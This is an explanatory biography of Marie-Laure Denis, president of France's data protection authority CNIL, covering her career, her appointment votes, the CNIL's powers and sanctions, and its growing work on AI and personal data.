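# Marie-Laure Denis: from the Conseil d'État to president of the CNIL

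## What did Marie-Laure Denis do before she led the CNIL?

Marie-Laure Denis (born 1967) is a French senior civil servant who has been president of the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), the French data protection authority, since February 2019 and is now in her second five-year term. She began her career at the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and spent most of the fifteen years before her appointment at the regulators of broadcasting, telecommunications and energy.

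A data protection authority has a say over AI because AI systems use data about people. Developers train models on text, images and recordings, much of it about identifiable people, and users then type in more. Many young people now confide personal and even intimate matters to chatbots, as the CNIL noted when it published a survey with the French health insurance group VYV. Anyone can download an open-source model, retrain it on new data and publish the result, and the CNIL maintains a tool for tracing which models are derived from which. Data protection law applied to these uses of personal data before the EU had a law specifically for AI.

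### The CNIL and the rules it applies

A law of 6 January 1978 created the CNIL after public anger over SAFARI, a government plan for a central database through which different state services could identify any citizen. It now oversees companies' files as well as the state's. The CNIL (2026) defines personal data as any information about an identifiable person. A name identifies someone directly, while a telephone number or a voice does so indirectly, as can a combination of details such as a woman's address, date of birth and membership of a particular association. Deleting the names from a file is therefore not enough to exempt it from the law.

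The main rules come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. An organisation that collects personal data needs a precise and lawful purpose. It may use only the data that this purpose requires, for a limited time, and it must keep the data secure. People can ask an organisation to show them their data, correct it or erase it.

The GDPR also changed how regulators work. Philippe Latombe, the member of parliament who reported on Denis's nomination, described the change at her hearing in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house (*Compte rendu n° 44*, 2019). Previously, regulators exercised much of their control in advance, when organisations declared their files or asked for permission. Now organisations must build in protection from the start and answer for it afterwards, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.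 Denis took over the CNIL eight months after the GDPR took effect. In 2025 the CNIL received 20,150 complaints and imposed fines totalling almost €487 million.

The CNIL is an independent administrative authority, a French public body that regulates a field without taking orders from a minister. Denis had already worked for three such bodies before she led it. Her home institution, though, is the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which rules on disputes between the state and citizens or companies and advises the government on draft laws and decrees.

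### Training, and twelve years between court and politics

Denis graduated from Sciences Po in 1988 and took a law degree at the university of Paris X a year later. She then attended the École nationale d'administration, which trained France's senior officials until 2021, in the class named after the philosopher Condorcet. She joined the Conseil d'État in 1992. Graduates of the school chose their posts in order of final ranking, and the few places at the Conseil d'État usually went to those near the top.

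Members of the Conseil d'État rise through three main ranks. An *auditeur* is a junior member, who studies case files and drafts decisions for colleagues to debate. The next rank is *maître des requêtes*, followed by *conseiller d'État*, the senior rank that Denis now holds. She became a *maître des requêtes* in 1995, according to the biography that Arcep (2011), the telecommunications and postal regulator, issued when she joined its board. *Biographie Marie-Laure DENIS*, from the Ordre des avocats au Conseil d’État et à la Cour de cassation, the bar whose lawyers plead before the two high courts, dates her time in that rank only from 1998 to 2002. This is probably because members can keep their rank while they work elsewhere.

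Between two periods at the Conseil d'État, she worked at the Paris city hall as deputy director of Mayor Jean Tiberi's cabinet, responsible for culture, education, youth and sport. Arcep's biography gives her start date there as 1995 and the bar's gives it as 1996, but both give 1998 as the year she left. After returning to the Conseil d'État, she also taught at Sciences Po and served three times as vice-chair of the panel that recruits trainee judges and prosecutors.

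From 2002 to March 2004 Denis directed the cabinet of Christian Jacob, the junior minister for the family. She was at the same time deputy director of the cabinet of Jacob's superior, Jean-François Mattei, the minister for health, the family and disabled people. In France, a cabinet is a politician's own staff of advisers. A minister picks them, and they normally leave when the minister does, unlike the ministry's permanent officials. The director runs the team, passes the minister's instructions to the administration and settles most disagreements before they reach the minister. Denis told the Sénat, the upper house, in January 2019 that she had learned legal rigour and how to work in a collegial body at the Conseil d'État, and that she had learned from working in cabinets how the state takes decisions.

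### Broadcasting: the CSA, 2004 to 2011

She moved into regulation in March 2004, when the president of the Sénat, Christian Poncelet, chose her for the Conseil supérieur de l'audiovisuel (CSA), the radio and television regulator that is now part of Arcom. The president of the Republic and the presidents of the two houses of parliament each chose three of the CSA's nine members. Denis replaced Jacqueline de Guillenchmidt, who had left for the Constitutional Council, and took over her files. According to the CSA's *Rapport d’activité 2004* (2005), Denis chaired the working group on radio and co-chaired the one on pluralism, news ethics and election campaigns.

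The election work began at once. Some broadcasters had announced estimates before 8 p.m. on the night of the first round of that month's regional elections, so for the second round the CSA required channels to display a clock, with seconds, from 7.55 p.m. Campaigns for elections in New Caledonia and French Polynesia and to the European Parliament followed in May and June. The CSA also fined the radio station Fun Radio €50,000 in May for covert advertising, and in June it renewed the licences of fifty radio stations in the Rhône-Alpes region. The members took these decisions together, and the CSA's report does not show how any of them voted.

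The largest project of the period was digital terrestrial television. Analogue broadcasting had room for only about half a dozen national channels because each needed its own frequency, while digital compression fits several channels into one frequency. The CSA set the launch for 31 March 2005, with 14 free channels that viewers could receive through a simple adapter. The signal was to reach 35% of the population at first and 85% in 2007, and pay channels were to follow from September 2005. The established broadcasters faced new rivals for viewers and advertising. The CSA awarded licences after calls for applications, and in December 2004 it opened a call for eight more slots.

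Politicians appointed the CSA's members, which raised the question of whether it could be independent of them. This applied to Denis, who came straight from a minister's staff and whose former employers, like Poncelet, belonged to the centre-right. The senator François Marc (2004) examined the CSA that spring for his *Rapport d'information*, interviewing people who knew it and sitting in on a plenary session two months after she arrived. He concluded that it acted with real independence and that members' professional backgrounds seemed to matter more than who had appointed them. His report was mainly a budget review, so this is more an informed impression than a finding. The law also gave members some protection, since nobody could dismiss them during their six-year term and they generally could not serve a second one.

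Denis nevertheless stayed for almost seven years. A member who replaced someone mid-term served out the remainder, and could then receive a full term if that remainder was less than two years. This exception would explain how long she stayed.

Her biographies give different dates for her departure from the CSA. The bar's gives 2010, but the CNIL (2024) gives 2011, which is correct. She was still a member on 12 October 2010, when the CSA's college appeared before a parliamentary committee, as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 04* (2010) shows. Arcep still described her as a member on 9 January 2011, when it announced her arrival there. On 23 January, the CSA renewed a third of its college, and the new list in its *Rapport annuel 2010* omits her. *Marie-Laure Denis*, a profile from the IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, has her at the CSA until 2016. That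 cannot be correct, because the same profile places her at Arcep from 2011 and the law barred CSA members from holding any other public post.

### Telecommunications: Arcep, 2011 to 2017

President Nicolas Sarkozy appointed Denis to Arcep's seven-member board by a decree of 7 January 2011, and she replaced Edouard Bridoux. Parliament had created the regulator in 1996 to open telecommunications to competition, and added postal services to its remit in 2005. By 2011 the markets it oversaw were worth almost €60 billion a year, according to Arcep (2012). Some biographies say Denis's term ended in 2016 and others say 2017. The Journal officiel's *Décret du 30 décembre 2016 portant nomination d’un membre* (2016) gave her seat to Monique Liebert-Champagne from 4 January 2017.

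During these years, a fourth mobile operator disrupted the French market. Orange, SFR and Bouygues Telecom had shared it until Free began selling mobile plans at much lower prices in January 2012. Free had few masts at first, so it paid Orange to carry its customers' calls wherever its own network did not reach, an arrangement called roaming. The regulator had to consider how long this should last. Without roaming, a newcomer could not offer national coverage, and there would be little new competition. But permanent roaming would give it less reason to finish its own network, and rivals that had paid for theirs could fairly complain.

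### Back to the Conseil d'État, and doubts about her profile

From 2017 Denis was again a judge at the Conseil d'État, where she prepared cases for decision as rapporteur in the sixth chamber of the litigation section. She also belonged to the section that writes the Conseil's reports and studies. Until she moved to the CNIL in 2019, she also sat on the disputes and sanctions committee of the energy regulator, the Commission de régulation de l'énergie. The committee settles disputes over access to the electricity and gas networks and can penalise companies that break the rules.

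At her hearing in the Sénat, some senators doubted that this was the right preparation. Jean-Yves Leconte told her that her CV would have suited the CNIL of ten years earlier. Pierre-Yves Collombat said that heads of such authorities typically came from an elite corps and then ministerial cabinets, and argued that a CNIL president should know enough about technology not to depend entirely on experts. Denis answered that the CNIL judges how a technology is used, not the technology itself, and that its staff included specialists who knew more than she did. She said that someone who combined law, regulation, European negotiation and complete mastery of technology would be a "five-legged sheep", a French expression for an impossible ideal.

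Her answer holds for much of the CNIL's work, since a good lawyer can judge whether an organisation has a lawful purpose or keeps data too long. It is weaker against Collombat's example, parliament's debate on a shared file for passports and identity cards, where the problem was to find the technical design that would best prevent misuse. The committee's chairman, Philippe Bas, offered a better defence when he said that parliament gave the CNIL a college of 18 members because no single person has all the skills.

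### The lesson about dialogue

In January 2019, Denis told both houses of parliament that regulation by dialogue is often more productive than unilateral methods when a market is in upheaval. She said she had learned this from the arrival of digital television and of the fourth mobile operator, and gave the Sénat the example of the roaming contract between Free and Orange.

A 2015 law had given Arcep the power to change that contract itself. The board, which included Denis, preferred to publish guidelines that told the two companies what result the regulator wanted, and Arcep pressed them hard to negotiate. They agreed on their own timetable for ending the roaming, and Arcep never had to use its new power.

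The case partly supports her. Arcep got an agreement without imposing one, and companies that have set their own terms have less to contest in court. But Free and Orange negotiated knowing that Arcep could rewrite their contract if they failed, and nothing in her account suggests that dialogue would have worked without that threat. She also chose the example herself, and her account ends at the timetable, before anyone could know whether the companies would keep to it.

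It is also unclear how far the method carries over to data protection. Arcep was dealing with two companies that already had a contract to renegotiate. The CNIL supervises everyone from village councils to Google, and can hold talks with only a few of them. Some breaches also leave nothing to discuss, such as Fun Radio's covert advertising, for which the CSA simply fined the station. Denis had qualified her claim with "often", and she did not present dialogue as a substitute for penalties. In the same two speeches, she said that the CNIL should impose sanctions only where necessary and in proportion, but must not hesitate to do so, because its authority and credibility were at stake.

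## How was she appointed, and what can a CNIL president decide?

Denis's two speeches of January 2019 were part of a procedure that no previous CNIL president had gone through. The CNIL's members used to elect their president. Philippe Gosselin, a deputy who also sat on the CNIL, said at the hearing in the Assemblée nationale that he and his colleagues had never before questioned a candidate for the post.

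The President of the Republic now makes the appointment under Article 13 of the Constitution, which applies to posts of particular importance for rights and freedoms or for the nation's economic and social life. The President proposes a candidate, whom the law committee of each house of Parliament questions in public. Each committee then votes by secret ballot, and the two count their ballots at the same time. The President cannot make the appointment if at least three fifths of the combined votes are against it, excluding blank and spoiled ballots.

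Parliament therefore has a veto, but it is difficult to use. The President can appoint someone whom most of those voting oppose, as long as the opposition stays below 60%. Under the Assemblée's rules, the rapporteur, who sends the candidate written questions and opens the questioning, must belong to an opposition or minority group. Denis's rapporteurs in 2019 and 2024, Philippe Latombe and Philippe Pradal, both came from small parties allied with Emmanuel Macron, the President who had proposed her.

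### The votes of 2019 and 2024

In 2019 the deputies voted 35 to 2 for Denis. The senators voted 13 to 5 for her, with three more casting blank or spoiled ballots, according to the Sénat. Loïc Hervé, a senator who sat on the CNIL, took no part. Of the 55 valid votes across the two committees, 7 were against her, and blocking her would have taken 33. Because the rule pools the votes, the senators could not have blocked her alone. If all 18 who cast valid votes had opposed her, the total against would have been 20.

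Macron proposed her again on 21 November 2023, and both committees heard her on 17 January 2024. The deputies voted 30 to 7 in her favour, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2024), and another seven cast blank or spoiled ballots. The CNIL announced that both committees had given a favourable opinion. She therefore cleared the threshold, since the combined opposition could not exceed half without a majority against her in at least one committee.

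Her support among deputies had weakened, though. Three of the 38 who voted in 2019 did not support her, compared with 14 of 44 in 2024. The ballot was secret, so nobody can be sure why, but the Assemblée elected in 2022 had many more opposition members than the previous one.

Denis has chaired the CNIL since 2 February 2019. Macron reappointed her for five years by a decree of 30 January 2024, published in the Journal officiel the next day. The law allows CNIL members only one renewal, so her presidency should end in early 2029.

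### What the college decides

Denis is one of the 18 members of the college. Four are members of parliament, six come from the high courts and two from the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, as the CNIL explained to the Assemblée nationale. Five more were chosen for their expertise, and the last is the president of the commission that handles access to administrative documents.

Denis and the other members of the CNIL jointly adopt its opinions on draft laws and decrees, and its guidelines and recommendations for companies and public bodies. A CNIL opinion may therefore differ from what Denis would have written alone. The government must ask for an opinion in many cases, but it does not have to follow it.

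The college gave 102 opinions on draft texts in 2023. In *Audition de Mme Marie-Laure Denis en vue de sa nomination*, Denis (2024) argued that this number should if anything fall, because ministries now understood data protection better and the college could spend the time on guidelines, including for the private sector, which its opinions rarely concern. The government can also leave the CNIL out when the stakes are high. It did not consult the CNIL on a provision in a November 2023 law about switching on electronic devices remotely during criminal investigations. The government is not legally required to consult the CNIL when a bill only sets out the principle of such a measure without detailing how it will use data.

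### What the president decides alone

The CNIL president decides whether to open an inspection, in which CNIL staff visit an organisation, ask it for documents or examine its website. If they find a breach, she can send a reminder of the law or a formal notice, which orders the organisation to comply by a deadline. A formal notice is not a penalty, and she can keep it confidential. According to the CNIL, Denis issued 168 formal notices and 33 reminders in 2023.

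For example, she sent formal notices to 38 municipalities over cameras that read number plates. She told the Assemblée nationale in 2024 that municipalities could use them to check whether drivers had paid for parking, but not to record offences. Yoann Gillet, a deputy from the far-right Rassemblement national, objected that some municipalities were storing the plates only so that investigators could request them, under agreements with the state. Denis replied that in such cases the police or gendarmerie had to carry out the checks themselves. She said the interior ministry shared her reading of the law and had helped the CNIL draw up the list.

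For stronger measures, the president refers a case to the restricted committee, a group of CNIL members with its own chair. This committee can issue a reprimand, order an organisation to change what it does or impose a fine. Denis does not sit on it, because someone who brings a case has already formed a view of it. She influences sanctions by choosing which cases to refer, since the committee cannot take up a case by itself.

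That choice had large consequences for police drones. During a Covid-19 lockdown, the police flew them to spot people breaking the rules. The Conseil d'État later banned their use at one demonstration because no law authorised it. Denis then referred the matter to the restricted committee, which some months later barred the police from using drones anywhere in the country until a law allowed it. Parliament later passed one. The police now need an order from the prefect, the state's local representative. People can challenge that order in court, and each département has a quota.

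### Limits on her power

The restricted committee cannot fine the state. In 2023 it ruled on two ministries that had used a payroll file to send more than 2.3 million public employees a video promoting the government's pension reform. A tenth of the complaints the CNIL received were about this message. Denis did not have to refer the case to the committee, but she did, and it issued a reprimand. When the deputy Paul Molac asked her whether that was enough, she said that the bad publicity had been a real penalty. But the video had already reached its audience by then, and a ministry planning a similar message risks no more than a reprimand and bad publicity.

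When a company operates in several EU countries, the GDPR gives the lead to the authority of the country where it has its European headquarters. For most of the largest foreign companies, that country is not France. In January 2019 the CNIL was leading only about fifteen of some 600 cross-border complaints, although 400 of them concerned France. It had just fined Google, but Denis told the Assemblée nationale that it was able to do so only because Google had not yet made its Dublin office responsible for personal data. Google had since made that change. When another authority has the lead, the CNIL can press it to investigate but cannot take over the case.

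The CNIL has more freedom to act on cookies, the small files that advertisers use to track people online, because a separate EU directive covers them and each country enforces it directly. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2026), Denis said the CNIL had imposed €953 million in fines over cookies since 2019, including €903 million on the largest foreign platforms.

In 2019, the senator Jean-Yves Leconte warned Denis that the state would have to pay if a company got a large fine overturned in court. She answered that the state also keeps the money from fines, and that the CNIL should reduce the risk by making fines proportionate and legally sound.

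### The simplified procedure

In 2022 Parliament created a faster sanction procedure for simple cases. The chair of the restricted committee, or a member the chair appoints, decides alone, usually on the written file. The fine cannot exceed €20,000, and the CNIL does not publish the organisation's name. This procedure produced 24 of the 42 sanctions in 2023, totalling €264,500, or about €11,000 each.

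Denis wanted to raise the number of sanctions under the simplified procedure to around a hundred a year, and ordinary sanctions from about twenty to about thirty. The simplified procedure has not reached that pace. It led to 119 sanctions between its creation and December 2025, according to figures Denis gave in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 24* (2025). The combined number of ordinary and simplified sanctions still rose sharply, to 148 over 2024 and 2025.

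The simplified procedure increases the number of cases but adds very little to the total fines. Between 2019 and January 2024, the CNIL imposed €594 million in fines, of which €510 million came from ten decisions against the largest digital companies.

### Staff and workload

The CNIL had about 200 staff when Denis arrived and 288 full-time posts on 1 January 2024, an increase of 44%. Complaints grew at almost the same rate between 2018 and 2023, but other parts of the workload grew much faster, as the figures from Denis show:

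| | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 11,077 | 16,109 |
| Data breaches reported to the CNIL | 1,170 | 4,668 |
| Requests to exercise rights through the CNIL | 4,264 | 24,176 |
| Sanctions | 11 | 42 |

Most organisations did not have to report breaches until May 2018, so the second row overstates the growth. The third row covers requests about files that people cannot consult directly, such as police records. About 95% of these requests concern the national register of bank accounts.

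Inspections have not kept pace with complaints. The CNIL has carried out between 300 and 400 inspections a year since 2018, with 340 in 2023 and 323 in 2025, and Denis planned to hold them at that level. There was one inspection for every 47 complaints in 2023 and one for every 62 in 2025, though many inspections do not start from a complaint. The CNIL resolves most complaints by persuading the organisation to comply. In 2022 and 2023 it dealt with more complaints than it received, for the first time in over ten years.

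The CNIL is independent but relies on the government and parliament for its money. Its 2019 budget of €18 million came from a programme run by the General Secretariat of the Government, which works for the prime minister. Denis has asked for more resources since before she took office, and she promised the Sénat that she would "lay siege" to the General Secretariat.

She mainly compares the CNIL with its British and German counterparts. She told deputies in 2019 that the British authority had 500 staff and the German one 700, and in 2024 that both had more than 1,000. On these figures, the CNIL went from two fifths of the British authority's size to less than three tenths, even though it was growing quickly. The comparison is rough. Germany has a larger population and divides the work between federal and regional authorities, and Denis advised caution about the German number. The British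 authority also enforces freedom of information law, which France leaves to a separate commission.

Her case for more resources has become stronger since 2024. In December 2025 she told the Assemblée nationale that the CNIL's budget had stayed level and its staff had barely changed, while new EU laws had given it more to do, for example on targeted advertising and health data. She warned that without more resources it could not fully meet people's expectations. She also said that complaints had risen by 28% that year. The final count was 20,150, up from nearly 18,000 in 2024. That is about half the increase she reported, but it still meant more work for roughly the same number of staff.

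Jean-François Coulomme, a deputy from the left-wing La France insoumise, agreed at the same hearing that the CNIL could not absorb so much work, but he wanted organisations to collect far less data, which would leave less to steal and less to supervise. Much of his proposal would depend on enforcing the GDPR's existing limits on data collection, and the CNIL would need staff to do that.

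## How did AI become a priority of the CNIL?

Denis did not mention AI when she appeared before the Assemblée nationale on 30 January 2019. When the deputy Marietta Karamanli asked for her ambitions and priorities, Denis answered that the next president's priority would be to make the GDPR work, according to the Assemblée nationale. That meant explaining it to companies, public bodies and citizens, and handling complaints, which had risen by 37% since the GDPR took effect. She also wanted to recruit engineers to meet new technological challenges, but did not say which challenges.

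Five years later, in her written answers of January 2024, Denis told deputies that the CNIL would help regulate AI whatever formal role it received, because AI relies on huge amounts of data, much of it personal. She listed AI after the protection of children online and cybersecurity, though she did not present the list as a ranking. In the same document, she described AI as one of the more recent subjects of her first term.

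The CNIL had taken an interest in AI before Denis arrived. A 2016 law gave it the task of leading debate on the ethical questions that digital technology raises, and in December 2017, under her predecessor Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, it published a report on the ethics of algorithms and AI. The report proposed the principles of fairness, meaning that an algorithm should not work against the people who use it, and vigilance, meaning that organisations should keep checking systems whose effects they cannot fully predict. In the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), its director of legal support, Thomas Dautieu, cites the 2017 report as proof that the CNIL has dealt with AI for years. His point is fair, but the report was not binding, and the CNIL had no AI team to follow it up.

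### What filled the first years

The largest project of Denis's first term concerned advertising cookies. Many websites let visitors accept cookies with one click but made refusing them much harder. The CNIL first wanted sites to offer a way to refuse on the opening screen. Denis told the Assemblée nationale in April 2026 that this took three years. The CNIL consulted the industry, published guidelines and gave companies time to adapt before it began inspections and fines. She said that most sites now comply, and that inspectors have turned to designs that bury the refusal option among other information.

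The CNIL's largest fines were still for cookies long after AI had become a priority. On 1 September 2025, the restricted committee fined Google €325 million and the online fashion retailer Shein €150 million. Together, these make up about half of the €953 million in cookie fines issued since 2019, by Denis's count. Google had shown ads in Gmail that looked like emails, without asking users for consent, and had not clearly told people opening an account that they would have to accept advertising cookies.

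Covid-19 took up much of 2020. LINC (2026), the CNIL's innovation laboratory, lists tracing the disease among its themes for that year, along with cookies. The government launched StopCovid, an app that used Bluetooth to record which phones had been close to each other and warn people who had been near someone infected. The college gave opinions on the project. After inspections, Denis gave the health ministry formal notice in July to correct several faults. The first version of the app, for example, sent a user's whole contact history to the central server, including encounters too brief or distant to matter. The ministry made the changes, and she closed the case in September.

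Health data caused a longer dispute. France's national platform, which gives researchers access to health records, stores them with Microsoft. The college has consistently held that a European company should host them, because American law can force an American provider to hand over data even when its servers are in Europe. In April 2026, Denis told deputies that Microsoft was still the host, although the government had announced a move to a European-controlled service within months.

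The cookie campaign mattered for AI because Denis wanted to reuse its method. In 2024, she summed up the method as "consult, clarify, control" and said she would like to extend it to other technologies. The CNIL has since consulted widely on AI and published a great deal of guidance, but it has done less of the third step. The main breaches behind its sanctions in 2025 involved cookies, cameras filming employees, weak security and ignored requests from individuals, not the training of AI models.

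### Clearview AI

The CNIL punished Clearview AI, an American company, before most people had heard of ChatGPT. Clearview had copied billions of photographs from public websites and social networks to build a facial recognition search engine. A customer, typically a police force, uploads a picture of someone and receives other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages where Clearview found them.

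Individuals began complaining to the CNIL about Clearview in May 2020, and the campaign group Privacy International complained a year later. In November 2021, Denis ordered Clearview to stop collecting photographs of people in France without a legal basis and to delete those it already had. The company did not reply, and she referred the case to the restricted committee. In October 2022 the committee fined Clearview €20 million, the maximum, and gave it two months to comply or pay €100,000 for each further day. In 2023 the committee added €5.2 million because Clearview had provided no proof that it had complied.

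The GDPR covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, although Clearview maintained that the regulation did not apply to it because it had no office or customers there. The CNIL could act by itself because Clearview had no European headquarters.

Complaints started the Clearview case, but Denis herself decided to issue the formal notice and refer the case to the committee. The case also raised a question that chatbot developers would soon face: whether a company may collect personal data from the open web because the data is useful to it. The committee decided that Clearview could not, since people who post a photograph do not expect to end up in a police search engine.

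### The AI department and the action plan of 2023

In April 2021, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. Each country would need authorities to enforce it, and in August 2022 a Conseil d'État study for the prime minister recommended giving the central role to the CNIL. The CNIL therefore had a reason to build an AI team before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It announced an AI department with five members in January 2023, less than two months after that release. A public body rarely plans, funds and announces a new team that fast, so the department was probably not a response to ChatGPT.

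EU law therefore explains the department's creation better than ChatGPT does. Denis also deserves some credit. She has described the department as part of her effort to broaden the range of experts at the CNIL, who had long been mainly lawyers and engineers. For the same reason, she set up a team of economists and strengthened the innovation laboratory.

ChatGPT had a clearer effect on the action plan that followed in May 2023. Italy's data protection authority had temporarily blocked the service that spring, and the CNIL had received several complaints about OpenAI. The CNIL presented the plan as a response to recent developments in AI, particularly ChatGPT and similar systems. The plan had four parts: understanding how AI systems work and affect people, guiding their developers, supporting innovative companies, and auditing systems already in use.

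### A sandbox that suspends no rules

The CNIL's support for companies includes what it calls a sandbox, in which participants get advice on how to comply with their legal obligations. In many countries, a regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product while the regulator relaxes certain rules. The CNIL can't do this because French data protection law gives it no power to lift legal obligations, even temporarily.

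The CNIL chooses a theme and invites applications. A team of its lawyers, engineers or AI analysts then works with each selected organisation for six months. The team and the organisation first agree which questions are the most difficult, such as whether the project has a lawful purpose or how to explain it to users. The team checks the organisation's legal and technical analyses, runs workshops and reads its draft documents. At the end, the CNIL gives the organisation written recommendations and publishes a summary so that others with similar projects can use them.

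The sandbox opened in 2021, and in 2023 the CNIL devoted it to AI in public services. By January 2024, 12 organisations had received full support and 17 had received lighter support. Each call drew 25 to 60 candidates. In 2023 the CNIL added a separate programme, open to any subject, for digital companies with strong growth potential.

As evidence of success, Denis cited the number of applicants, smooth working relations, practical solutions and a questionnaire in which participants said they were satisfied. These show that organisations value the help, but not that their products handle people's data better because of it, and participants have an obvious reason to avoid criticising their regulator. The programme is also tiny compared with the number of organisations that use AI, so its influence depends mostly on whether others read the published summaries.

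### What the recommendations ask of a developer

The CNIL published its first recommendations on developing AI systems in April 2024 and added others in 2025, after public consultations with companies, researchers, associations and unions. They now consist of 13 practical sheets and a checklist, and represent the position of the CNIL's college as a whole rather than Denis's alone.

Part of the impetus came from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national authorities agree common positions. In December 2024 it concluded that the GDPR often applies to a model trained on personal data, because the model can memorise some of that data. Developers needed to know what this meant in practice. In February 2025 the CNIL explained how to inform people whose data a model may have memorised, and how to handle requests to see, correct or erase it. In June it addressed "legitimate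 interest", one of the GDPR's legal grounds for using personal data.

Anyone who uses personal data needs a legal basis. Consent is the best known, but an AI developer can hardly ask everyone who has written on a public website. The usual alternative is legitimate interest, which allows a company to use data without consent if it meets three conditions. The CNIL has set out what each condition requires.

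Suppose a company plans to use posts from a public DIY forum to train an assistant that answers questions about home repairs.

1. **The interest must be legitimate.** The company has to define a lawful and specific aim. Developing a repair assistant for sale would qualify, while collecting posts in case they prove useful one day would not.
2. **The data must be necessary.** The company needs the advice in the posts, but probably not usernames, profile pictures or locations. If it could train an equally good assistant on anonymous text, it would have to do that.
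3. **The effect on people must not be disproportionate.** Forum members wrote for each other and may not expect a company to copy their posts. Some will have mentioned an address or an illness. The company can reduce the harm by leaving out irrelevant sections, removing identifying details, telling members about the project and letting them object before training starts. It should also stay away from sites that use technical signals to refuse automated copying.

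If the intrusion is still too great after all this, the company must find another legal basis or give up the data. The third condition is the most open to argument, since two honest developers could weigh the same forum differently. The CNIL (2025) acknowledged in its summary that many respondents to the consultation asked for clarification or more examples. Some wanted a separate sheet on generative AI, or on images and voices.

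The GDPR may also apply to a finished AI model. According to the CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), a model is anonymous, and therefore outside the GDPR, if no one could extract personal data from it by means they are reasonably likely to use. This is difficult to test, particularly for small companies, because the research is scattered and there is no standard test. In 2025 the CNIL therefore began an 18-month project, described in its *PANAME*, to build a shared software library for such tests. The project's partners include the French cybersecurity agency and the state's centre of expertise on digital platforms.

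### AI moves to the top of the plan

The CNIL's strategic plan for 2022 to 2024 singled out augmented cameras, data transfers to the cloud and smartphone apps. It covered AI mainly through the cameras. The plan for 2025 to 2028, published in January 2025, puts AI first. In December 2025, a speaker at the Assemblée nationale summed up the task as reconciling the GDPR with the AI Act. The plan also includes the protection of minors and cybersecurity, which came before AI in Denis's answers of 2024.

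When the AI department opened, it belonged to a directorate for technologies and innovation. By September 2025, this had become the Directorate for Technologies, Innovation and Artificial Intelligence, according to a CNIL chart. One member of the college, the computer scientist Claude Castelluccia, is responsible for AI.

The department has barely grown, though. Denis wrote in the 2025 annual report that it had six people, about 2% of the CNIL's staff, and would need more. Lawyers in other departments also work on AI, and the head of the economic affairs department helped prepare the recommendations. But six people is a small team for a first priority, especially with supervision under the AI Act still to come.

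Demand from outside the CNIL has grown faster. In a 2025 survey of data protection officers, who oversee GDPR compliance inside organisations, 60% said they were often involved in AI projects, and many wanted more help. According to Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*, the CNIL's 2026 programme included guidance on AI at work and in health care, and also covered software that transcribes and analyses calls and video meetings.

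### Models, teenagers and schools in 2026

On 26 August 2026, the CNIL released a new version of Genmod, its tool for tracing open-source models, which the AI department built with the innovation laboratory. Berkouk and Charles (2025) had explained in *Open source AI project* that such a tool might be useful because personal data is hard to follow across so many models and datasets. If a model has memorised someone's data, models derived from it may contain that data too. Genmod shows which models to check, but someone still has to test each one to find out whether the data is there.

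The CNIL has also extended its work on AI from developers to users. With VYV, it surveyed 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland about chatbots. In France, 48% used AI to talk about intimate or personal subjects, according to the CNIL (2026). Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026) reported that across the four countries, 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal matters with a chatbot, compared with 37% for psychologists. Friends (68%) and parents (61%) ranked highest.

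The full study, Ipsos BVA's *L'impact des usages de l'IA sur la santé mentale des jeunes européens* (2026), surveyed members of an online panel in January 2026, with quotas for sex, age and region. The answers show how young people say they use chatbots, but a single survey cannot establish whether chatbots harm their mental health or whether unhappy teenagers are more likely to turn to them. The finding matters to a data protection authority in either case, because companies now receive confidences that people might once have shared only with a friend or a doctor. In November 2026, the CNIL and VYV published a booklet that combined the results with testimonies and expert views.

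That same month, the Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide body of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution with eleven principles on AI in education. The CNIL chairs the assembly's working group on digital education, as the CNIL's *IA et éducation* notes. This gave it influence over the issue, but the assembly cannot bind schools or software companies, and national authorities will have to apply the principles through their own laws.

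### The Uber penalty

The largest penalty connected with this work came from the Dutch data protection authority, which announced on 21 August 2026 that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software suspend drivers' accounts without human review. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The CNIL worked with it on the inspections and the evidence, and later examined the draft decision, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The same complaint had already led to Dutch fines of €10 million in 2023 and €290 million in 2024.

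The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. The Dutch data protection authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers for possible fraud or low customer ratings. Suspended drivers lost their income from Uber, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent exclusion. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that "a computer should not make decisions on its own" when the consequences are major.

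The case had little to do with the CNIL's turn towards AI, and Denis did not start it. The drivers complained more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, and the rule they relied on covers any fully automated decision, whether the software uses machine learning or a simple threshold. But the case shows that the GDPR can already lead to very large fines for automated decisions, even without the AI Act.

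Uber disputes the findings. It says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent exclusions, according to a news report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext. Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because the company excluded only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and leaves out temporary suspensions, which were a large part of the case. Uber has stopped the practices in question and appealed against the fine. No court had given a final ruling as of October 2026, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

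## What does she argue about AI, and who disagrees?

On 11 September 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Denis told deputies that France had to understand AI, support the people who build and use it, and control what they do with it (Denis, 2023, *Audition devant la Commission des lois de l'Assemblée nationale*).

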